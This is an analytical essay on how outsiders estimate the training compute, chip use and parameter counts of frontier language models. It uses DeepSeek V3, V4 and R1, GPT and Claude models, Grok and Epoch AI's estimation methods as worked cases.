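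Meta's hours also illustrate the lost time that DeepSeek's figure may omit. While training was running, Meta's chips each ran at 380–430 trillion FLOP/s, fast enough to perform the estimated operations in 24 to 28 million chip-hours. The remaining 10–20% of Meta's 30.84 million hours must have been spent on interruptions, later training stages, or operations such as attention that the six-per-parameter rule leaves out. An analyst who multiplied the total hours by the published utilization would overestimate the operation count by 11–26%.

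The same model card gives 7.0 million GPU hours for Llama 3.1 70B and 1.46 million for the 8B model. If Meta trained both on roughly 15 trillion tokens, the chips averaged about 25% of their BF16 peak for the 70B model and 14% for the 8B. Some of those hours may have gone to work other than pre-training. Even so, someone who knew the company, the type of chip and the total hours, but assumed 40% for the 8B model, would have estimated nearly three times too much training compute.

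### The doubts about V3

DeepSeek's figures attracted little suspicion until January 2025, when the company drew worldwide attention by releasing R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Some people then accused DeepSeek of understating V3's training run, partly because the model seemed too good for the reported compute. Llama 3 70B had taken about twice as much compute and scored considerably lower. Critics also pointed to reports that DeepSeek owned far more than 2,048 chips, though a company can train a model on a small part of its stock.

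Epoch AI replied that the figures were "if anything high" for a model of V3's design. It argued that, with utilization at only 23%, the question was why the run had cost so much, and it blamed the difficulty of moving tokens between experts. It attributed V3's better scores to improvements in model design that Llama 3 70B lacked, and perhaps also to better data.

Epoch AI's case about the GPU-hours becomes stronger once the chip version is corrected, since 17% utilization is even easier to reach than 23%. The run looks less wasteful in the BF16 comparison, where V3's chips did as much useful arithmetic per second as Meta's. The argument from test scores isn't really about GPU-hours. If V3 had used several times as much compute as reported, DeepSeek would have had to understate the tokens as well as the hours, because outsiders can check the number of active parameters against the weights.

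### What agreement between the two methods proves

For V3, the operation count and the hardware figures imply a plausible training speed, so DeepSeek's account is consistent and physically possible, but this test is fairly easy to pass. H800s running continuously at their full FP8 peak would need about 460,000 GPU-hours to do 3.3×10^24 FLOP, and DeepSeek states nearly six times as many. If DeepSeek had stated half as many hours as it did, the implied utilization would have been 35% of the FP8 peak, which is high for a mixture of experts but not impossible.

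The test cannot detect a developer that understates tokens and GPU-hours in the same proportion. If DeepSeek had trained V3 on 29.6 trillion tokens over 5.3 million GPU-hours and then halved both figures in its report, the calculated speed per chip would be the same. Outsiders can confirm only two of the numbers in the comparison, the active parameters from the weights and the chip's peak speed from Nvidia. The tokens, the number of chips and the training speed all come from DeepSeek. Zhao and colleagues add useful detail in their paper, but they also work for DeepSeek.

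Outsiders can check some of that detail. DeepSeek has published its software for exchanging tokens between experts and for multiplying matrices in FP8, so anyone with enough H800s can measure whether it runs as fast as DeepSeek reports. A successful test would be good evidence that 2,048 chips could process 272.8 billion tokens a day, but it would not show how many days they did so.

A failed comparison would be more informative than a successful one, because if a developer's numbers implied a speed above the chip's peak, at least one of them would have to be wrong. A comparison may also expose honest mistakes, such as reporting the total size of a dataset instead of the number of tokens processed.

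### The undisclosed chips behind V4

V4's training compute can't be estimated this way, because DeepSeek has not disclosed its chips or GPU-hours. At V3's speed per chip, V4-Pro's pre-training of 9.7×10^24 FLOP would have taken about 7.9 million H800-hours, or 160 days on 2,048 chips. This is only an illustration, since the main accounts of V4's training don't list H800s among the chips used.

The software test on Nvidia and Huawei chips in the *DeepSeek-V4* report is little help. The reported speed-ups, 1.5 to 1.73 times for general workloads, are for inference (running a finished model), not training. The version of the software that DeepSeek released publicly is written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system.

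Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reports that a senior Trump administration official said in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H800, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. This could violate American export controls. The official expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used the chips. The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say* reports that the official also expected DeepSeek to claim publicly that it had used Huawei's chips. The official was anonymous, and neither report includes technical evidence.

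When V4 came out in April, some of the press credited Huawei. Tom's Hardware wrote that V4 avoided American suppliers "by training on domestic Ascend chips", and Fortune attributed a similar statement to DeepSeek. These reports fit the official's prediction, but the press could have written the same thing if the claim about Huawei were true.

*Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) reported in June that, according to the Shenzhen government, a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910C chips had post-trained all of V4-Pro's parameters. If the announcement is accurate, it is evidence that Ascend chips can train a model of that size, at least for a short phase. However, the work was done by a Huawei-led team on a model that DeepSeek had already pre-trained, so it is not evidence of which chips DeepSeek used.

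Later reports make it less likely that V4 was trained mostly on Huawei's chips. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* cites two people who said that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors to expect the first deliveries of Huawei training chips in the fourth quarter of 2026 at the earliest. V4's pre-training ended at least five months before then. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) likewise describes the next model, V5, as the one that could extend the partnership with Huawei from inference to full training.

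The most specific evidence comes from V4's weights. How a program generates a model's random starting values can depend on the hardware. In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (November 2026), Will DePue recovered traces of these values that had survived training, then searched for the hardware and settings that would reproduce them. For the smaller model, V4-Flash, the traces matched Blackwell, and DePue confirmed the match on physical Blackwell chips. Earlier DeepSeek models matched the Hopper generation, which includes the H800.

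The match identifies the chips that created the starting values. Unemployment Labs acknowledges that this suggests, but does not prove, that Blackwell chips also did the training, since a developer could create the starting values on one machine and train on others. Together with the timing of Huawei's deliveries, the match makes Nvidia chips the more probable training hardware, at least for V4-Flash. Even if we knew Blackwell chips did the training, we would have only the peak speed in the hardware formula, not the number of chips or the training time, so V4's compute estimate still depends on its token count.

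## Estimating models whose developers disclose neither size nor hardware

DeepSeek didn't disclose which chips it used to train V4, but it published the model's size and the number of tokens it was trained on. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually publish none of this for their leading models, so an analyst can't fill in either formula and has only indirect evidence: the model's test scores, its price and speed, the facts it can reproduce, and the number of chips its developer has.

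### Reading compute off test scores

Models trained with more compute tend to score higher on tests, so an analyst can estimate a model's compute from how much other models needed to reach the same score. Epoch AI collects scores on many tests for models whose compute it knows, such as Llama 3 and Nemotron 4. The tests include MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. For each test, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve of score against the logarithm of training compute. Scores start near the level of guessing, climb, and flatten as they approach 100%. The compute at which the curve reaches the undisclosed model's score is the estimate from that test. Epoch AI repeats this for every test on which the model has a score and takes the median of the estimates.

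The simplest S-shaped curve is the logistic function:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, m is the value of x at which models score 50%, and k sets how steeply the curve rises. Solving for x gives:

x = m + ln(score / (1 − score)) / k

Suppose a test has m = 24 and k = 2 (made-up values). A score of 80% then corresponds to 4.9×10^24 FLOP and a score of 95% to 3.0×10^25. An increase from 50% to 52% raises the estimate by only 10%, while one from 95% to 97% raises it by 84%. A few mistakes in the answer key could shift a score by two points, so a test that the best models have almost mastered is nearly useless for estimating their compute.

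Epoch AI checked the method by removing models of known compute from the data, refitting the curves, and estimating the removed models' compute from their scores.

| Model held out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0×10^24 | 4.6×10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0×10^24 | 3.4×10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9×10^24 | 1.5×10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8×10^25 | 2.6×10^25 | 0.7 |

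Across all the models, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. That is accurate enough to tell a small training run from a very large one, but not to tell which side of a nearby threshold a model is on. For example, the estimate for Qwen2.5 72B is above 10^25 FLOP, but the true figure is below it.

Epoch AI used the method for many of the best-known closed models of 2024 and early 2025. It estimated that training took 3.6×10^25 FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.8×10^25 for GPT-4o and 6.4×10^25 for GPT-4.5.

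### Efficient models and wasteful ones

The curve gives the compute that a model of typical efficiency would need to reach a given score. If a developer reached that score with a quarter of the compute, the estimate is four times too high, which is roughly what happened with DeepSeek-V2. Better data and better design both lead to overestimates. So does distillation, because the student model gains ability from a teacher whose training compute isn't counted in the student's total.

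Epoch AI tried to reduce the bias by fitting its curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, reasoning that the closed models it wanted to estimate were probably even more efficient. This correction becomes outdated as training methods improve. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) compared open models released at different times and found that, at a fixed number of parameters, scores on GPQA's hardest subset rose by about two percentage points a month. Li held size constant, not compute, but a curve fitted to last year's models would have the same problem. Epoch AI chose not to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro from its scores because the model came out later than the others and the estimate would probably have been too high.

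It also excludes reasoning models, which do a lot of extra computation while answering. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was better at many tasks, so an analyst who went by test scores would have put the two models in the wrong order. OpenAI had put more effort into post-training, and Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new techniques allowed a tenfold cut in pre-training compute for the same performance.

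Estimates from test scores can also be too low. In the same article, Epoch AI uses about $200 million as a rough figure for GPT-4.5's pre-training, and suggests in a note that training cost only slightly less than the roughly $500 million spent on Grok 4. At the cost per operation that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, those amounts would buy between 2×10^26 and nearly 5×10^26 FLOP, three to seven times the estimate from test scores. Neither cost figure comes from OpenAI. If either is about right, GPT-4.5 got unusually low scores for its compute, so the curve gave too low an estimate.

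The estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more encouraging, because it roughly matches a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the model cost "a few $10M's to train". At Grok 4's cost per operation, the estimated 3.6×10^25 FLOP would cost about $35 million. The comparison is rough because chip prices changed between the two runs and "a few" could mean anything from two to perhaps six or seven.

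These estimates are also unsuitable for studying how scores depend on compute. The models would lie close to the curve only because their compute was estimated from it. Epoch AI records how it obtained each figure so that researchers can exclude such models.

### Size from price and speed

To generate a token, a chip has to read the parameters it needs from memory, so larger models are slower or more expensive to run. Companies spread the cost by processing many customers' requests in one batch, because the chip can then read the parameters once for all of them. Bigger batches make each token cheaper but make each customer wait longer. Companies can therefore offer the same model on the same chip at different combinations of price and speed, and a smaller model can be both cheaper and faster.

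Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, calculated these combinations for GPT-4 and for imaginary scaled-down versions of it, assuming that GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters and that the models ran on Nvidia H200 chips at $3 an hour. OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-4o, which generated 100–150 tokens per second, and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo, which generated no more than about 55. Allowing for a profit margin, Erdil concluded that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or around 200 billion parameters, but warned that this could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

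A size estimate based on price and speed depends heavily on the assumed profit margin. Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and delivered about 60 tokens per second. By Erdil's calculation, a company with a very well-tuned system might have been able to offer the original GPT-4, at 1.8 trillion parameters, on those terms and break even. Erdil assumed that Anthropic was making a substantial profit and settled on about 400 billion parameters, less than a quarter as many.

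Speed also depends on how the company runs the model, so an analyst who saw only GPT-6 Astra's fast mode could estimate a different size than one who saw only its standard mode.

An estimate of a model's size can be used to check an estimate of its training compute, though it isn't enough to produce one. If GPT-4o had 200 billion parameters and used all of them for every token, 3.8×10^25 FLOP would mean training on about 32 trillion tokens. That is twice as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, and a mixture-of-experts design would require still more. OpenAI may have used that many, but it is at least as likely that the size estimate is too low or the compute estimate too high. The same calculation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives an unremarkable 15 trillion tokens.

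Erdil also thought Anthropic had probably distilled Claude 3.5 Sonnet from a larger model. Amodei later said it "was not trained in any way that involved a larger or more expensive model". If that is true, Erdil was wrong about the method, though the size estimate may still be right.

### Size from what a model remembers

Research that Li cites puts the limit on what a model can store at roughly two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Two recent methods use this limit to estimate a model's size from its answers alone.

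*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates a model's size from how well it has memorized texts that almost every developer's training data will contain, such as *Alice in Wonderland* and the US Constitution. Nikolić gives the model fragments of 4 to 24 tokens from 37 of these texts and asks for the next word. A full test takes 123,000 prompts. Nikolić reduces the accuracies to a single index and fits a curve of size against that index for 19 open models that use all their parameters for every token. When Nikolić left each of these models out of the fit in turn, every estimate was within a factor of two of the true size.

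For mixture-of-experts models, Nikolić claims only a minimum size, which is the higher of two figures. The first is half the estimate from the curve. The second is the size of the largest reference model, out of 19, that the target clearly beats. For 16 open mixture-of-experts models, the minimum was between 11% and 86% of the true size. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, for example, has a trillion parameters, but the method shows only that it has at least 111 billion. The comparison with reference models cannot give a minimum above 405 billion parameters, the size of the largest one. About one in ten of its findings that one model is larger than another was wrong, so a closed model could be smaller than its estimated minimum.

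Li instead estimates a model's size from how well it answers questions about obscure facts. The test has 1,311 usable questions in seven tiers of difficulty, many about the founding years of institutions and the work of little-known computer scientists. A model can't work out such answers by reasoning, so better training methods should not help it much, and Li found almost no improvement over time among models of the same size. Across 93 open models, the score rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. The 90% interval for Li's estimates extends a factor of 3.2 in either direction. For GPT-5.5, the estimate is about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Only a few open models in the data have a trillion parameters or more, so Li's estimates for the largest closed models extrapolate beyond most of the evidence.

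Li's first version estimated GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, reran Li's code and found that its scoring didn't match the paper's description. Wrong answers lost points, but the code raised any negative tier score to zero, which inflated the scores of small models because they guess wrongly more often. About 9% of the questions were also ambiguous or had wrong answers, in some cases because two researchers shared a name. After they corrected both problems as far as they could, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion. They don't consider that a good estimate either, only a sign of how sensitive the method is.

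Li replied with results for a range of scoring rules, which put GPT-5.5 at between 1.9 and 10.4 trillion parameters, and accepted that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised paper removes the penalty for wrong answers. Fit to the open models is not enough to choose between scoring rules. Sturb and LawrenceC found a penalty that fitted those models better than Li's original choice but gave sizes for closed models that they thought were too low.

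Li's method can also underestimate the size of models that refuse to answer, because it counts a refusal as a wrong answer. Anthropic trained some of its models to decline when unsure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1% and refused 85% of the questions in one of the harder tiers. On Li's line, that drop would imply that the newer model is about 22 times smaller. The table compares the two methods' estimates, in billions of parameters. The last figure for Sonnet 4 comes from its score and the slope of Li's line.

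| Model | Minimum (Nikolić) | Estimate (Li) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 111 | 2,200 |
| GPT-5.4 | 111 | 1,100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 | 1,600 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 405 | 766 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 405 | about 50 |

The methods don't contradict each other for the first four models, but they leave a twentyfold gap for GPT-4.1. For Sonnet 4, Li's estimate is far below Nikolić's minimum, even allowing for its margin of error. Refusals probably explain this, and Li also treats the estimates for models that refuse as minimums.

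Some outside evidence supports the approach. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, has said that Grok 3 and Grok 4 each have 3 trillion parameters. Li did not use either model to fit the line, and estimated both at about 2 trillion, with 3 trillion well inside the interval.

Even an exact size would leave training compute very uncertain, because how much a model remembers depends mainly on its total parameters, while compute depends on its active ones. Among mixture-of-experts models, Li found that total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores, while active parameters explained 41%. If GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters and trained on as many tokens as V4-Pro (33 trillion), pre-training took about 2.8×10^25 FLOP with 3% of its parameters active, as in V4-Pro, or 9.3×10^25 with 10% active. Li's margin of error widens the range to between 9×10^24 and 3×10^26 FLOP, without allowing for a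 wrong token count.

### Ceilings from a company's chips

Multiplying the number of chips a developer has by their peak speed, the longest plausible training time and a high utilization rate gives an upper limit on its training compute. Analysts often take the time between two major releases as the longest plausible training time. This assumes the developer trains its main models one after another. If it starts a run long before releasing the previous model, the run may last longer than the time between releases, and the limit may be too low.

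OpenAI has disclosed the total power capacity of its data centres, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* converts to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. Training one model on all of them for 90 days at 50% of their BF16 peak would take 6.5×10^27 FLOP. This is about 13 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, so it is a very loose upper limit on the training compute of any one OpenAI model.

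To get a tighter limit, analysts have to judge what share of its chips a company would commit to one run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* applies this reasoning to a run of 10^27 FLOP when OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs. Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer that the run would need at least 200,000 of them, and that using about half the stock for three months "would be pretty irresponsible". The arithmetic is sound, since 250,000 H100s at 50% utilization would take 94 days. OpenAI also needed chips to run experiments and to serve customers, which by one estimate took 44% of its compute. But a company that expected a large enough gain might accept the disruption, so You's argument makes such a run unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

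The number of chips a company owns can also differ from the number it uses. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, SpaceX, which now runs the xAI data centres, rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Counting chips by owner would make SpaceX's ceiling too high and Anthropic's and Google's too low. A company can also keep chips secret, as the dispute over V4's hardware shows. OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Astra, more than 100,000 GPUs, is a minimum, so it can't be used to set a ceiling.

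### How Epoch AI grades its estimates

Epoch AI assigns each record in its database to one of three confidence classes. Each class gives a range that Epoch AI expects to contain the true value 90% of the time.

| Class | Width of the interval | Typical reason | Range around an estimate of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 either way | The developer reports the figures, or the only guess is an ordinary one such as utilization | 3.3×10^24 to 3×10^25 |
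| Likely | Factor of 10 either way | Further details are ambiguous, such as the number format | 10^24 to 10^26 |
| Speculative | Factor of 31 either way | Basic inputs such as hardware and training time are themselves guesses | 3.2×10^23 to 3.1×10^26 |

A single grade covers a model's training compute, parameters and dataset size, and reflects whichever recorded figure is least certain. A model with a well-documented compute figure can therefore have a poor grade because Epoch AI had to guess its dataset size.

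Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate. Leaked data analysed by SemiAnalysis and cited by Transformer suggest that OpenAI trained it on around 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. At 95 days and 30–50% of the A100's peak, that gives 1.9×10^25 to 3.2×10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's figure is 2.1×10^25. The range is narrow if the leak is accurate, but OpenAI has not confirmed the chips or the training time, so the uncertainty factor of 31 for speculative estimates allows for the leak being wrong.

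In its mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI used slightly different labels. It rated GPT-4 "low-precision" and Claude Opus 4 "speculative", one step lower. It estimated that Opus 4 was trained with 1.5×10^26 FLOP, mainly by reasoning that the model was larger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and might have matched the scale of GPT-4.5 and Grok 3.

### Grok 3 and Grok 4

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies it as the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* reports Musk's statement that pre-training took ten times as much compute as for Grok 2. It infers from the timing that xAI used its Colossus cluster, with around 100,000 H100s.

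Epoch AI estimated that Grok 2 took 3.0×10^25 FLOP to train, so Musk's tenfold ratio gives 3.0×10^26 for Grok 3. Epoch AI's own estimate for Grok 3, based on hardware, training time and company statements, is 4.6×10^26. On 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their BF16 peak, training would take 88 days at the lower estimate and 135 days at the higher one. The estimates differ by a factor of 1.5, which is small enough to justify Epoch AI's "high-precision" label for Grok 3 if the public statements are accurate.

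Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4's training took 246 million H100-hours, or about 102 days on 100,000 chips, by scaling up what it knew about Grok 3's training by an assumed amount. Elsewhere, it gives the run's compute as roughly 5×10^26 FLOP. Dividing the compute by the chip-hours gives 565 trillion FLOP/s per chip, or 57% of the H100's BF16 peak, whereas Meta reached 38–43% in its large Llama 3.1 runs. Grok 4's chips could have reached 57% if xAI did much of the training in FP8. Otherwise, either the estimate of hours is too low or the estimate of compute is too high. At the usual 30–50% of the BF16 peak, 246 million H100-hours would amount to 2.6×10^26 to 4.4×10^26 FLOP.

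Epoch AI then estimated the electricity used. It multiplied an H100's draw of up to 700 watts by 2.03 for the other equipment in the data centre and by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, then took three-quarters of the result because chips rarely draw full power throughout a run. Over 246 million chip-hours, this comes to about 310 gigawatt-hours, an average of 126 megawatts if the run lasted 102 days. Because Epoch AI calculated this figure from the same chip-hours, it adds no evidence about compute, but data on the site's actual power use could provide a separate check. Epoch AI describes xAI's statements as often vague and acknowledges significant uncertainty in both the FLOP and the chip-hours.

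### Fewer models with a figure

Epoch AI already lacked compute figures for 26 of the 70 notable new base models of 2023. Its mid-2025 list shows that figures are also missing for some of the largest models. It gave no figure for eight of the 33 models it believed to be above 10^25 FLOP. Three of the eight generate video, and the other five are language models from OpenAI and Google, including o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

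In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the model with the largest known training run. It also reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run of mid-2026 would have taken about 2.5×10^27 FLOP. Growth may have slowed, but more likely at least one developer has passed Grok 4 without releasing enough information for outsiders to tell. Post-training makes newer models even harder to estimate, because developers now use far more compute for it and rarely report how much. DeepSeek-R1 is an exception, because DeepSeek later published figures that outsiders could compare with their estimates.

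## Estimating the compute of reinforcement learning, and the test case of DeepSeek-R1

When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, its paper gave no compute figures. Epoch AI estimated them from the training method and a few graphs. In September 2025, DeepSeek disclosed the chips, hours and settings it had used in a revised paper, which *Nature* also published. Epoch AI's estimate was nearly a hundred times too high for operations but only three to five times too high for cost.

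### Why six operations are not enough

In reinforcement learning the model has to write the text it learns from. For R1, DeepSeek used a procedure called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to the same question and a program scores each one. In mathematics, an answer scores 1 if it matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. The program then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

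advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, no answer differs from the mean, so the model learns nothing from them, even though generating them took just as much computation.

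For each token, DeepSeek's method takes 2 FLOP per active parameter to generate it, 2 to run it through a reference model once the answer is finished, and the usual 6 to train on it, for a total of 10, excluding attention. The reference model is an earlier copy that keeps the new version from drifting too far. PPO, an older algorithm, also trains a second model to predict the score. This model is usually about as large as the main one, so it would add at least another 6.

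The number of tokens is also harder to find than in pre-training, because it depends on how many answers the model writes and how long they are. R1's answers grew longer as training went on.

Chips also work much less efficiently during this phase. In pre-training they process all the tokens of a text together, but in reinforcement learning the model writes its answers one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a utilization of 15–35% for pre-training on H800s. For reinforcement learning they give 5–20% in the main text but 1–10% in the appendix. The two ranges lead to very different cost estimates, and R1 is a useful test of which range is more accurate.

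### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI used this formula for R1-Zero, the version that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, directly from V3's base model:

compute = steps × questions per step × answers per question × tokens per answer × active parameters × 8

It applies when the program updates the model once for each set of answers. Each further update on the same answers takes 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, because the model doesn't have to generate them again.

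The 8 consists of 4 for writing and 4 for the backward pass. Epoch AI doubled the usual 2 for writing because V3's attention saves memory by doing extra arithmetic. This extra arithmetic equals the parameter arithmetic once about 5,000 tokens precede the current one. Doubling was therefore generous for answers of 4,000 tokens, in which the average token has only 2,000 of the answer's tokens before it. However, Epoch AI left out the reference model and a separate forward pass for training.

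It read two of the inputs from graphs in DeepSeek's original paper: about 8,000 steps and an average of about 4,000 tokens per answer. For the others, 1,024 questions per step and 64 answers per question, it relied on DeepSeek's earlier work. The result was:

8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 × 37 billion × 8 = 6.2×10^23 FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that R1's reinforcement learning took 6.1×10^23 FLOP. At the speed of V3's pre-training, that would take about 500,000 H800-hours and cost $1 million at $2 an hour. Epoch AI called the batch size its biggest source of uncertainty. It thought 512 questions per step was quite plausible, and using that number would have halved the estimate.

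It also made two checks. DeepSeek served R1 to customers at 50 tokens per second, and at that speed writing 8,000 successive answers of 4,000 tokens would take seven or eight days, which seemed reasonable. At DeepSeek's discounted V3 price of $0.30 per million tokens, writing 2 trillion tokens would cost about $600,000, roughly in line with the estimate. Neither check could have exposed a wrong batch size, because the time calculation doesn't include the number of answers written in parallel and the price calculation used the same 2 trillion tokens as the estimate.

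R1 also needed fine-tuning and another phase of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI considered doubling its figure to cover them, but kept $1 million as its estimate for everything after V3, judging that figure about as likely to be too high as too low.

### DeepSeek's figures

The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1-Zero trained on 512 H800s for about 198 hours. Training R1 then took about 80 hours on the same number of chips, and creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000 GPU-hours. The total is 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

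They also report that each step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, for a batch of 512 answers. Epoch AI had assumed 65,536. The difference may come from confusion over the term "batch size". In the revised paper, DeepSeek's "batch size" of 512 refers to answers, not questions. If the 1,024 in its earlier work also referred to answers, Epoch AI should not have multiplied it by 64.

Another detail in the paper could mislead an analyst in the same direction. The model generated 8,192 answers at a time, which the program split into 16 batches, one for each of 16 successive steps. Multiplying 8,192 by the 10,400 steps would count every answer 16 times. According to the paper, training made 1.6 passes through the questions. At 32 questions per step, that implies a set of about 208,000 questions, while 512 per step would imply 3.3 million. DeepSeek lists about 150,000 questions for R1's reinforcement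 learning. That doesn't match 208,000 exactly, but it rules out 3.3 million.

Average answer length appears only in a graph. The table keeps Epoch AI's 4,000 tokens so that the other differences are easier to see.

| R1-Zero | Epoch AI's estimate | From DeepSeek's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Questions per step | 1,024 | 32 |
| Answers per question | 64 | 16 |
| Answers in total | 524 million | 5.3 million |
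| Tokens written, at 4,000 per answer | 2.1 trillion | 21 billion |
| Compute, by the same formula | 6.1×10^23 FLOP | 6.3×10^21 FLOP |
| H800-hours | about 500,000 | 101,000 |
| FLOP/s per chip | 343 trillion | 17 trillion |
| Cost at $2 an hour | about $1 million | $202,000 |

The true compute was probably somewhat higher than 6.3×10^21 FLOP. At step 8,200, DeepSeek raised the limit on answer length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and answers became much longer. If they averaged 16,000 tokens from then on (an assumption), the model generated about 35 billion tokens in all. Adding the reference model, the separate forward pass and the extra attention for long answers would bring the total compute to about 2×10^22 FLOP.

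Even if every answer had run to the length limit, the formula would give 6.3×10^22 FLOP, a tenth of Epoch AI's original estimate. Attention over such long answers would add to that, but not nearly enough to make up the difference.

### How the errors offset each other

The cost of training depends on the number of operations divided by the speed of the chips. Epoch AI overestimated the operations by a factor of about 97 and the speed by a factor of about 20, so its cost estimate for R1-Zero was too high by a factor of about five. If we assumed longer answers, both errors would shrink by the same factor, and the cost error would stay the same because DeepSeek reports the GPU-hours directly. Epoch AI's cost estimate for the whole of R1 was too high by a factor of 3.4.

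Epoch AI had calculated that reinforcement learning would rival pre-training in GPU-hours only if utilization fell to around 5%, and called such figures unrealistic. Measured the same way, against an FP8 peak of 1,500 trillion FLOP/s, actual utilization was between about 1% and 4%. Epoch AI was still right that reinforcement learning cost much less than pre-training, because it used far fewer operations.

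The published settings suggest that some of the time went to waiting for the longest answers. DeepSeek needed 650 rounds of generating answers for its 10,400 training steps, so each round, including the 16 steps that followed, took about 18 minutes. At 50 tokens per second, an answer of 4,000 tokens takes 80 seconds, but one of 32,768 takes 11 minutes. If the program waits for the last answer before it starts training, many chips have little to do for much of the round. DeepSeek used speculative decoding to finish the longest answers sooner, and may have generated text faster than it did for customers. Its software also moved models out of the chips' memory between phases, which may have added time.

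R1-Zero's utilization of the H800's BF16 peak was 1.7% by the simple count and about 5.5% by the fuller one. Both are within the 1–10% range in Denain and Wu's appendix. The 5–20% range in their main text would have led to an underestimate of the cost, because it implies only 9,000 to 35,000 GPU-hours for 6.3×10^21 FLOP. The appendix range implies 18,000 to 177,000, which includes the actual 101,000.

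To fine-tune R1, Guo and colleagues trained on about 800,000 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, and went through them two or three times. That took 1.9×10^21 to 2.9×10^21 FLOP, or 30–46% of the simple count for R1-Zero. But at the speed of pre-training, it would have needed only about 2,000 GPU-hours, or 2% of R1-Zero's time. Two phases of post-training can therefore differ far more in cost than in FLOP.

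### Was DeepSeek hiding a large number?

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) had drawn the opposite conclusion from DeepSeek's silence. In *DeepSeek Debates*, they argued that the first R1 paper left out compute because the figure would have shown that DeepSeek had more GPUs than its public story suggested. They expected reinforcement learning, and above all the creation of synthetic data, to require considerable compute. They believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper GPUs.

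DeepSeek's figures contradict that explanation. It used 512 chips, a quarter of the cluster it had already reported for V3, and making the synthetic data took the equivalent of ten hours on those 512 chips. Publishing these numbers in January would not have revealed a larger stock of chips.

The figures come from DeepSeek and outsiders can't audit them, but they are consistent with each other. If R1-Zero had taken five times the reported GPU-hours with the same settings, utilization would have been around 1% or less, which is hard to believe of a company that had worked so hard on efficient software. To hide a much larger run, DeepSeek would probably have had to misreport the batch size or the number of steps as well as the GPU-hours.

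However, the disclosure covers only the runs that led to R1, so it is not evidence against Patel and colleagues' broader claim that DeepSeek owned many more chips and spent far more on research than its papers suggest.

### What the $294,000 leaves out

The figure excludes the training of the base model. R1-Zero and R1 both started from V3's base model, and DeepSeek had put V3's cost at $5.576 million. Together, V3's pre-training, its extension to longer texts and R1's additional training took 2.93 million GPU-hours, of which R1's part was 147,000, or 5%.

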